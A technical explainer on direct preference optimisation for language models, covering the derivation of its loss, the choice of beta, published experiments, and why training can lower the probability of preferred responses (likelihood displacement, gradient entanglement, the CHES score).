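# Direct preference optimisation: what it changes in a language model's token probabilities, and its side effects

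## What direct preference optimisation is

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one as better. Developers usually apply it after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given responses by raising their probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. RLHF fits a second network, the reward model, to people's judgements and then trains the language model by trial and error to earn high scores from it. DPO changes the language model's probabilities directly, without a reward model or trial and error. Its loss (the number that training reduces) depends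 only on the two responses in each pair.

### Tokens and the probability of a response

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. In a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always sum to one, so a token can gain probability only if others lose it.

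The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next position. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write x for the prompt, y for the response and π for the model, which gives, for a response of n tokens:

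π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Such products are tiny. If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Developers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, about −45 in this example. A change in the sum doesn't show which tokens changed. A response can lose five units of log-probability because many tokens became slightly less likely or because one token became much less likely.

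### From imitation to preferences

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises log π(y | x), the log-probability of a given response y to a prompt x, so the model learns to imitate whatever its examples contain. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers. Demonstrations are also costly, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer.

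A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. The labels are relative, so both responses may be good or both may be poor.

RLHF uses the pairs indirectly. Developers start with an SFT model, sample two responses to each prompt and ask people to choose the better one. They then fit the reward model, often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and response. In the last phase, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning because text consists of discrete tokens, so they cannot directly differentiate the score with respect to the model's weights through the sampling step. The procedure takes a lot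 of computation because the language model has to keep generating text throughout training. Liu and colleagues note that PPO also adds another network, the critic, which estimates the expected reward.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts with the assumption that RLHF makes about people's choices. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their scores. With y⁺ for the preferred and y⁻ for the rejected response:

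P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = exp r(x, y⁺) / (exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻)) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. To fit a reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the pairs, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

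RLHF then sets the language model a goal with two parts. The model should earn a high average reward, and it should stay close to the reference model, π₀, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over responses that the trained model itself would write. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they part. The goal is to maximise

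average reward − β × KL divergence from π₀

where the constant β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text resembling what it learned from, and without a brake the language model may collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

This problem has an exact solution if the model can take any distribution over responses. Dividing the goal by −β turns it into a minimisation of the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β. The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β). The multiplied values no longer sum to one, so a normaliser Z(x), their sum over all responses, divides each of them:

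π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The remaining expression to minimise is the KL divergence between π and π⋆, minus log Z(x). The term log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimal model is therefore π⋆, which is the reference model's distribution reweighted towards responses with higher reward.

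An example with three possible responses shows the size of the tilt. Their reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.79, and dividing each of its entries by Z gives the last column. C goes from the least likely response to the most likely. B has a higher reward than A but still loses a little probability, because a response gains probability only when exp(r/β) exceeds Z. With β = 5, the probabilities would barely change, to about 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26. With β = 0.1, the model would write C almost every time.

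For real text nobody can compute Z, because the sum runs over every possible response. With the 131,072-entry vocabulary that Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, report for the first version of the Swiss open model Apertus, there are about 10⁵¹ different sequences of just ten tokens. The central idea of DPO is to read the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the model that is best for it:

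r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The term with Z depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, and in that difference the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel. Putting the model in training, π, in place of the unknown best model gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)))

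The implicit reward of a response is β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)). The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss falls as the margin grows. In the table's ideal solution, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are about −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are the true rewards, each reduced by log Z, so the gaps between them are unchanged.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution still allows any set of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can describe. If the difference between two reward functions depends only on the prompt, they predict the same choices and have the same best model. Each such family of reward functions corresponds to exactly one language model, provided the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this correspondence.

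For each pair, the loss depends on the log-probabilities of both responses under the trained model and the reference model, and the reference model's values never change. The trained model starts as a copy of the reference, so every margin starts at zero and every pair's loss at log 2, about 0.69. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to raise the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. Training doesn't generate text or measure the KL divergence, and the reference model enters the loss only through the two ratios.

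Published values of β vary widely, partly because they multiply different things. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, used 5 for a model from the open Olmo 3 family. Xu and colleagues used 25 in one stage and 0.1 in another, but the stage with 25 used a length-normalised loss, which averages the log-ratios over a response's tokens instead of summing them as the original loss does. For a 250-token response, 25 times the average equals 0.1 times the sum.

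### Where the pairs come from

On-policy data are responses sampled from the model in training, and off-policy data are responses from other models or from people. In the original recipe, developers sample both responses from the reference model and ask people to choose between them. These samples are on-policy at the first step, when the trained model is still identical to the reference model, and become less so as the trained model changes. Developers often prefer to reuse public datasets, whose responses came from other sources. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training a reference model on the dataset's preferred responses, so that it assigns such text a higher probability.

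Many recent datasets are off-policy by design. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning version of their open model on pairs in which the preferred response came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected response from a related model with 0.6 billion. Xu and colleagues collected responses from 24 models of very different sizes, had another language model score them, and paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest.

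Online DPO keeps the data on-policy by sampling new responses during training. In the version *Ministral 3* (2026) describes, the current model writes two responses to a prompt and a reward model ranks them. The loss is still DPO's, but this version requires generating text during training and running a separate reward model, two steps that DPO was meant to remove.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled test, a version of GPT-2 continued the opening words of film reviews, with the goal of producing positive sentiment. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the researchers could plot reward against KL divergence directly. Across 22 training runs covering all the methods, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even outperformed PPO with access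 to the classifier's own scores, so a poor reward model cannot explain PPO's lower results here.

The team used OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge summaries of Reddit posts by GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, against human-written ones. DPO's win rate was about 61% and PPO's 57%, each at a sampling temperature of 0, where a model always takes its most likely next token. On news articles, which were absent from the training data, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%. DPO's win rate also fell less than PPO's as sampling became more random.

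DPO's four-point lead over PPO in summarisation is small relative to the uncertainty in the judging. In a direct comparison, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time when told only to pick the better summary, and 54% when also told to consider concision. That seven-point difference between prompts is larger than DPO's lead. The team had noticed that GPT-4 favoured long, repetitive summaries more than people did, and used the second prompt for its main results.

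The third task was dialogue, with 170,000 conversations from the AI company Anthropic and a model of 2.8 billion parameters. DPO was the only method with modest computing needs that improved on the dataset's preferred responses. It roughly matched a procedure that needs much more computation, which samples 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. This part of the study gives little evidence on how DPO compares with RLHF, because the team could not get a public PPO model to outperform the untuned base model and used the 128-sample procedure as a stand-in.

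Like direct preference optimisation, the "unlikelihood" baseline raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, but it has no reference model and does not give more weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Its summaries of the Reddit posts degenerated into repetitions of the word "when". Rafailov and colleagues attributed this to lowering the rejected response's probability without constraint.

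In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training (the training that follows a model's first pass over raw text), Lambert recalls that developers took until about the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that worked for DPO. The method then spread through the open models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2.

### Its place in current training

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that by 2024 open recipes had settled on SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to, say, a mathematics problem. Ettinger and colleagues kept that order for Olmo 3, though they remark that most recent projects to build reasoning models had left out preference training. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) stops after DPO. *Thomson* (2026) places DPO before reinforcement learning because preference pairs teach things like output format more efficiently,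 while Xu and colleagues run it afterwards to improve general qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Ministral 3's instruction-following models go straight from SFT to online DPO. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) outline pipelines without DPO. These use SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own text and learns to match the probabilities that specialist teacher models assign to that text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls that sequence the standard paradigm. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, likewise says that developers often skip preference tuning for agents and for reasoning with checkable answers. In late 2026, DPO is thus a common but optional stage in openly documented recipes, and it is most firmly established where quality must be judged because no program can check the answer.

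### Two responses out of many

The derivation concerns a distribution over every possible response, but the training data usually contain only two responses per prompt, and the loss has no term for any other. Training still changes the probabilities of other responses, because all the probabilities depend on the same weights and must sum to one.

In the three-response example, if the data contain only the pair in which C is preferred and A rejected, more than one model can reach the ideal margin of 2. The ideal model, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, has that margin, but so does a model that gives them about 0.025, 0.90 and 0.075. In the second model, the probability of C, the preferred response, has fallen from 0.20 to 0.075, and most of the probability is on B, which appears in no comparison. The DPO loss is the same for both models. RLHF's objective, reward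 minus β times the KL divergence, is 1.03 for the ideal model and 0.21 for the other, because both the reward and the penalty are averaged over the responses the model would write, including B. Comparisons that included B would remove the ambiguity here, but for a real prompt, almost every possible response is missing from the data.

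## Why the preferred response can become less likely

In the three-response example, one model reached the ideal margin even though the preferred response had lost more than half of its probability. Preferred responses often lose probability in training on real text too. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3 8B on comparisons of Reddit summaries. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected summaries both fell while the gap between them widened. In a run with Mistral 7B, both rose. The DPO loss permits either outcome, and the way a training step changes the weights can help explain which one occurs.

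### The gradient

The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Training moves the weights a small distance against it. Write m for the margin of a pair. The loss is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)). The reference model's terms are constant and drop out, which leaves

gradient of the loss = −β(1 − σ(m)) × (g⁺ − g⁻)

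where g⁺ is the gradient of log π(y⁺ | x) and g⁻ is the gradient of log π(y⁻ | x). A step against this gradient moves the weights along g⁺, exactly as SFT on the preferred response would, and against g⁻, which is SFT on the rejected response in reverse. DPO thus combines a push up on one response with a push down on the other.

The factor 1 − σ(m) weights each pair by its margin m. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training, when every margin is zero. It falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4, and rises to 0.88 at a margin of −2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs with small or negative margins.

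The same weight multiplies the upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the rejected one, and it depends only on the margin. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, even when this happens because the preferred response lost probability and the rejected one lost proportionally more. Because the update does not respond to the preferred response's drop in probability, some later variants add a term for that response alone.

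### β and the size of a step

In RLHF's objective, β is the price of moving away from the reference model. In the DPO gradient it appears twice, once as a multiplier and once inside the margin. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the strength of the two pushes as β(1 − a), where a stands for σ(m), and show that the effect of β depends on the sign of the margin. Let d be the amount by which the gap between the two log-probabilities has grown since the start, so that m = βd. The strength is then:

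| Growth of the gap, d | Strength with β = 0.1 | Strength with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.088 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

At the start, each pair's gradient is five times as large with β = 0.5 as with β = 0.1. The two gradients are equal once the gap has grown by about 5. By 20, the gradient is almost zero with β = 0.5, but still has about a quarter of its initial strength with β = 0.1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference because the gradient fades sooner. It does not shrink a gap that is already large. Common optimisers divide each gradient by its recent size, which cancels much of the fivefold difference at the start, but the fading still affects how much one pair counts relative to another.

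### A loss that depends only on a difference

Suppose the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt both start with a log-probability of −100. Training could move them to −90 and −120, or to −120 and −150. The gap grows by 30 in both cases, so with β = 0.1 the margin is 3 and the loss is 0.049. But in the second case, the preferred response becomes about 500 million times less likely.

The loss may also have no minimum at any finite margin. If people compare the same two responses many times and favour the first in 75% of cases, the average loss is lowest where σ(m) = 0.75, at a margin of about 1.1. If they favour the first every time, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.13 at a margin of 2 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. It would reach zero only at an infinite margin, where the rejected response has a probability of zero. This holds for every value of β, even if the rejected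 response is only slightly worse. Preference datasets usually contain each pair once, with one label, so the label always favours one response completely. In practice, the margins stay finite because the weight on each pair fades as its margin grows and because training has a limited number of steps.

Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), has a finite target. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write its loss for a pair as

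(d − 1/(2τ))²

where the constant τ plays a part similar to β's. With τ = 0.1 the target is d = 5, at which the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is about 148 times what it was under the reference model. If the gap grows beyond the target, the gradient changes sign and training narrows it again. IPO therefore bounds the margin even when the labels are one-sided. But its loss, too, depends only on d, so both responses can fall on the way to the target.

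### Likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues call this drop in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement". By their definition, it occurs when training reduces the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset. They apply the same test to single pairs. The preferred response can become less likely and still be more likely than the rejected one, as was often the case in their experiments.

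Because probabilities sum to one, other responses must gain what the preferred response loses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, as when they have the opposite meaning. A dataset contains one wording of each preferred answer, so a model can become less likely to produce that wording and still answer just as well. But a mathematics problem has few correct responses, so almost any shift away from them does harm. A fall in the preferred response's log-probability is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has become worse.

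### Averages over the reference model's text

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that in a common set-up the fall is inevitable. They start from an identity. If y ranges over responses sampled from the reference model,

average of β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) = −β × KL divergence between π₀ and π

This KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses, unlike the penalty in RLHF, which averages over the trained model's. It becomes positive once training changes the model's distribution, so the average implicit reward of the reference model's responses becomes negative. In the three-response example, the ideal model's implicit rewards average −0.33 when weighted by the reference probabilities.

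In that example the preferred response, C, still becomes more likely, because the identity constrains only the average over everything the reference model writes, and C is a fifth of that. But the original DPO paper recommended using SFT to train the reference model on the dataset's preferred responses. If that training fully succeeds, the preferred responses are typical samples from the reference model, so the identity applies to them and their average implicit reward has to fall.

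The 2024 paper tests this on summaries of Reddit posts with Pythia 2.8B, an open model. When SFT came first, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and the rejected summaries fell as the margin grew. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the implicit reward of the preferred summaries stayed above zero. Ren and Sutherland add that the fall is more severe when a model has had more SFT before DPO, as expected from the argument.

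This argument is strongest when SFT has fitted the preferred responses well. Let p be the distribution of preferred responses. The average of log(π/π₀) over p equals the KL divergence between p and the reference model π₀ minus the KL divergence between p and the trained model π. If the reference model matches p, the first term is zero and the average can only fall. SFT usually stops short of matching p, because developers make only a few passes over the data, so DPO can still bring the model closer to p and make the preferred responses more likely on average.

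With on-policy pairs, the reference model writes both the preferred and the rejected responses, so the identity applies to the two kinds together. For fresh pairs, the average implicit reward of the preferred responses is half the average margin minus β times the KL divergence. The preferred responses therefore become more likely on average only if the model separates the pairs by enough to outweigh its overall movement away from the reference model.

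### Overlapping gradients

The identity concerns where training ends up. Yuan and colleagues analyse a single step. DPO changes the weights by C(g⁺ − g⁻), where C is the learning rate times β(1 − σ(m)). For a small step, the change in a response's log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the change in the weights, that is, the sum of the products of matching entries. Writing ‖g‖² for the inner product of a gradient with itself gives

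change in log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ C(‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

change in log π(y⁻ | x) ≈ C(g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

In the first line, ‖g⁺‖² is the effect of the push up. The inner product g⁺·g⁻ is the side effect that the push down on the rejected response has on the preferred one. If the two gradients point in similar directions, weights that lower one response lower the other as well. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. It leaves three possible outcomes:

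| Inner product g⁺·g⁻ | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both ‖g⁺‖² and ‖g⁻‖² | Rises | Falls |
| Between ‖g⁺‖² and a larger ‖g⁻‖² | Falls | Falls further |
| Between ‖g⁻‖² and a larger ‖g⁺‖² | Rises further | Rises |

To this approximation, the preferred response cannot fall while the rejected one rises. The gap changes by C‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative.

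Suppose g⁻ is twice as long as g⁺, with ‖g⁺‖² = 1 and ‖g⁻‖² = 4. The log-probability of the preferred response then falls if the cosine between the gradients is above 0.5. At a cosine of 0.6, the inner product is 1.2, so the preferred response's log-probability changes by −0.2C and the rejected one's by −2.8C. At 0.4, the changes are +0.2C and −3.2C. Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected response often has the longer gradient, which makes it more likely that both log-probabilities fall than that both rise. SFT on the preferred responses tends to produce this imbalance, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits shrinks as the token's probability approaches one.

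Shared wording makes the inner product larger. Yuan and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label as the preferred response and the opposite label as the rejected one. In one dataset, each response was a single token, "Positive" or "Negative". A second dataset added "sentiment" after the label, and a third added "sentiment based on my judgement". The probability of the preferred response rose in the single-token dataset but fell in the other two, and it fell more with the longer ending. The cosine between the gradients soon turned negative for single tokens, but it was positive with a shared ending and increased with the length of that ending.

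In the same experiment, the preferred response became less likely in the two datasets with shared endings, even though the measured inner product did not exceed the threshold set by the exact condition. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. Their result is good evidence that shared wording contributes to the drop in probability, but weaker evidence for the threshold.

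Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, found closer agreement in Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, another small model. The preferred responses' log-probability rose slowly at first and then declined, and the quantity ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ also began positive and turned negative. The corresponding quantity for the rejected responses was negative throughout. A run can therefore start as intended and later make both preferred and rejected responses less likely, so measurements from the first steps don't reliably predict the final result.

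The two equations hold approximately for any model and any sufficiently small step. They give the conditions under which the preferred response becomes less likely, but they do not identify which features of a language model make its gradients overlap.

### Why free logits cannot produce the fall

The simplest case is a prompt with one-token responses and a model in which every logit is a separate number that training can adjust freely. Here g⁺ − g⁻ is +1 for the preferred token's logit, −1 for the rejected token's and 0 for all others. The log-probability of the preferred token then changes at a rate of

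1 − π(y⁺ | x) + π(y⁻ | x)

per unit step, which cannot be negative. Suppose that the preferred token is No, the rejected token is Never and the only other token is Yes, with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. A step of one unit changes them to about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02.

In a real language model, the logits are not independent. The network converts the text so far into a vector, the hidden state, and each token in the vocabulary has its own output vector. A token's logit is the inner product of its output vector with the hidden state. Razin and colleagues prove that the probability of a one-token preferred response still never falls if the hidden state is fixed and only the output vectors change. Each output vector belongs to a single token, so training can raise one logit without affecting the rest. Yuan and colleagues reach the same conclusion under narrower assumptions.

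Ren and Sutherland had proposed that the preferred response becomes less likely because of the squeezing effect, in which probability flows to the already most likely token when training pushes an unlikely one down. Razin and colleagues' proof covers the simple setting in which Ren and Sutherland derived this effect, and shows that the upward push on the preferred token always outweighs it there. A one-token preferred response can therefore become less likely only if training changes something the tokens share, such as the hidden state.

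### The geometry of No, Never and Yes

Let the output vectors be (1, 0) for No, (1.2, −0.5) for Never and (−1, 0.5) for Yes. No and Never are similar in meaning, and their vectors point in similar directions. To make No more likely relative to Never, training moves the hidden state along the difference between their vectors:

(1, 0) − (1.2, −0.5) = (−0.2, 0.5)

The inner product of each output vector with this movement gives the change in that token's logit per unit step: −0.20 for No, −0.49 for Never and +0.45 for Yes. No gains on Never only because Never falls faster. The probabilities develop as follows:

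| Units of movement | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

"No" starts out 8.5 times as likely as "Never" and ends up about 36 times as likely. The preference loss falls throughout, but the model's most likely answer changes from "No" to "Yes".

Subtracting the two vectors removes most of what No and Never have in common. The remainder points slightly away from No and clearly towards Yes. If the rejected token were Yes, the difference would be (2, −0.5), and the same kind of training would raise No's logit by 2 per unit.

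Razin and colleagues' first two theorems cover the general case of a single pair of one-token responses. By Theorem 1, the preferred token's log-probability falls faster when the sum of two terms is larger. The first term is the inner product of the preferred and rejected tokens' output vectors, which is 1.2 in the example. The second is the sum, over all remaining tokens, of each token's probability times the inner product of its output vector with the difference vector. Yes contributes 0.05 × 0.45 to this sum at the start and 0.60 × 0.45 after five units, which is why No falls slowly at first and then quickly. By Theorem 2, the log-probabilities of tokens in neither response change in proportion to how well their output vectors align with the difference vector, plus an amount that is the same for all of them.

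Razin and colleagues also split the difference vector into a part along the preferred token's output vector and a part at right angles to it. For the main pairs and models in their experiments, the part at right angles was always larger. Much of the training direction can therefore favour tokens unrelated to the preferred one.

The example changes only the hidden state. If the output vectors change too, their change pushes the probability of No upward, and the push is stronger when the hidden state vector is longer. Whether No becomes less likely depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues' theorems include both effects but treat each hidden state as a free parameter. In a real network, the hidden state comes from many layers of shared weights, so only experiments can show which effect is larger.

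### Experiments with one prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues ran such experiments with three open models. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it, and the answer was a single token. The researchers first trained the models with one pass of SFT on 1,000 of these prompts. They then picked one prompt at random and trained on it with DPO for 100 steps. They repeated this ten times for each pair of answers, with different prompts, and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

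The preferred token lost between 0.21 and 0.96 of probability. These figures are the largest drop between any two steps of training, averaged over runs, so many of them start from a peak that the token reached during training. The gains measured from the start to step 100 give a different picture:

| Model | Preferred / rejected | Largest drop | Main gains by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Yes after a space +0.60, Yes +0.18 |
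| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No after a space +0.44, no after a space +0.40 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes +0.71, Yes after a space +0.19 |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | No +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes after a space +0.69, yes +0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure +0.86 |

In four of the six rows, the preferred token was more probable at step 100 than before training, so those rows do not show displacement under the formal definition, which compares the model before and after training. In the other two, the preferred token's probability fell almost to zero, but the displacement was benign because other spellings of the same word took its place. A tokeniser treats "No", "no" and the versions of each with a leading space as different tokens, and the loss does not count the other spellings as preferred.

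The catastrophic shifts came early in training. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer No to Never, the probability of Yes rose by 0.40 on average within the first five steps, and Yes was among the three tokens that gained most in all eight runs that the researchers kept. By step 25 it had dropped out of that group, and "no" after a space had gained 0.90. In Gemma-2B, forms of yes were among the tokens that gained most at step 5 in only a few of the ten runs. The experiment shows that training a model to prefer one negative answer to another can sharply raise the probability of a positive one, but it does not show that the reversal lasts. The length of training therefore matters, because a run that ended after five steps would have kept the increase in the wrong answer's probability.

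### The role of supervised fine-tuning

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with base models that had received no SFT. The largest drops in the preferred token's probability ranged from 0.10 to 0.99. When they used IPO instead of DPO, with SFT beforehand, the largest drops ranged from 0.01 to 0.87. In one IPO configuration, the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.88 to 0.01, and "Yes" and "Sure" were among the tokens that gained probability. IPO's finite target for the margin therefore does not prevent the preferred token's probability from falling.

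The argument from KL divergence does not fully explain the results without SFT. The identity holds for any reference model, but it applies to the preferred responses only if they resemble the reference model's own text. These base models had not been trained to write the preferred tokens, and the tokens still lost probability. SFT on the preferred responses makes the fall more likely but is not necessary for it.

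This is consistent with the Pythia experiment, in which the implicit reward of preferred summaries stayed above zero without SFT. Implicit reward compares a response's probability with its probability under the reference model, whereas Razin and colleagues measured the drop from a peak to a later low. If a response starts at 0.2 under the reference model, rises to 0.9 and then falls to 0.5, its largest drop is 0.4, but its implicit reward stays positive because its probability remains above 0.2. The Pythia experiment also used a whole dataset of summaries, while Razin and colleagues used a single prompt with one-token answers.

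The gradient explains why SFT matters when it precedes DPO. Suppose that SFT has maximised the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The average of g⁺ over the dataset is then zero. In the first DPO step every pair has the same weight of 0.5, so the upward pushes cancel across the dataset and only the pushes away from the rejected responses remain. Any further change from the maximum can only lower the average log-probability of the preferred responses or leave it unchanged. If SFT stops before the maximum, some upward push remains, and the outcome depends on how strongly the gradients overlap. The argument from KL divergence therefore describes the extreme case in which SFT reaches the maximum, and gradient entanglement covers the cases in which it stops earlier.

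### Longer responses and the CHES score

When responses have several tokens, the geometry of the output vectors still matters, but so do the hidden states at different positions. Theorem 3 of Razin and colleagues compares the hidden state at every position of the preferred response with the hidden states at every position of both responses. Each comparison has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's predictions at the two positions. On average, more than 69% of these coefficients were positive across the models and datasets the researchers examined, so they replaced all the coefficients with 1. The result is a simple measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score.

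Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

If H⁺ is (3, 1) and H⁻ is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If H⁻ is (1, 2) instead, the score is 5 − 10 = −5. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability.

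The CHES formula has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, under which the preferred response becomes less likely if g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁺‖² is positive. They are similar because the gradient with respect to the output vectors is a sum of hidden states, each multiplied by the model's prediction error at that position, and the CHES score keeps the hidden states but drops the errors. This makes the score less exact, but it takes less computation because it requires only one pass of the model over the data and no gradients.

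To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank pairs from a random sample of 5,000 in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They took five groups of 512 pairs, from the bottom of the ranking, around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and from the top. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each group with DPO, and repeated this three times. In every model, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on the highest-scoring pairs severely reduced the probability of the preferred responses, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs increased it. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO.

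Two other measures of similarity failed the same test. One was edit distance, the number of changes that turn one text into the other, which earlier work had linked to the fall. The other was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden states. When the researchers ranked the pairs by either measure, the preferred responses gained probability in almost every group, and the few falls were small. Overlap in wording may cause the fall in a controlled case such as the sentiment labels, but it predicts the fall poorly in a varied dataset.

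The CHES score also partly reflects length. The rejected response was often longer than the preferred one in high-scoring pairs and often shorter in low-scoring pairs. Hidden states from different responses nearly always have a positive inner product (more than 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so each additional token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. A longer rejected response also tends to have a larger gradient norm, which under Yuan and colleagues' condition makes it more likely that the probabilities of both responses fall. Razin and colleagues did not test length separately as a predictor, so the percentile test cannot distinguish its effect from that of similarity. To filter data, they use a version of the score that corrects for the number of tokens.

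Training on other pairs in the dataset can further lower the preferred response's probability. For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues identify two ways in which training on a second prompt lowers the probability of the first prompt's preferred token, provided that the two prompts' hidden states have a positive inner product. One occurs when that token is the second prompt's rejected token. The other can occur even when the two pairs have no tokens in common. If the model, given the first prompt, already assigns a higher probability to the second pair's preferred token than to its rejected one, training on the second pair also shifts probability under the first prompt towards the second pair's preferred token and away from the first prompt's own.

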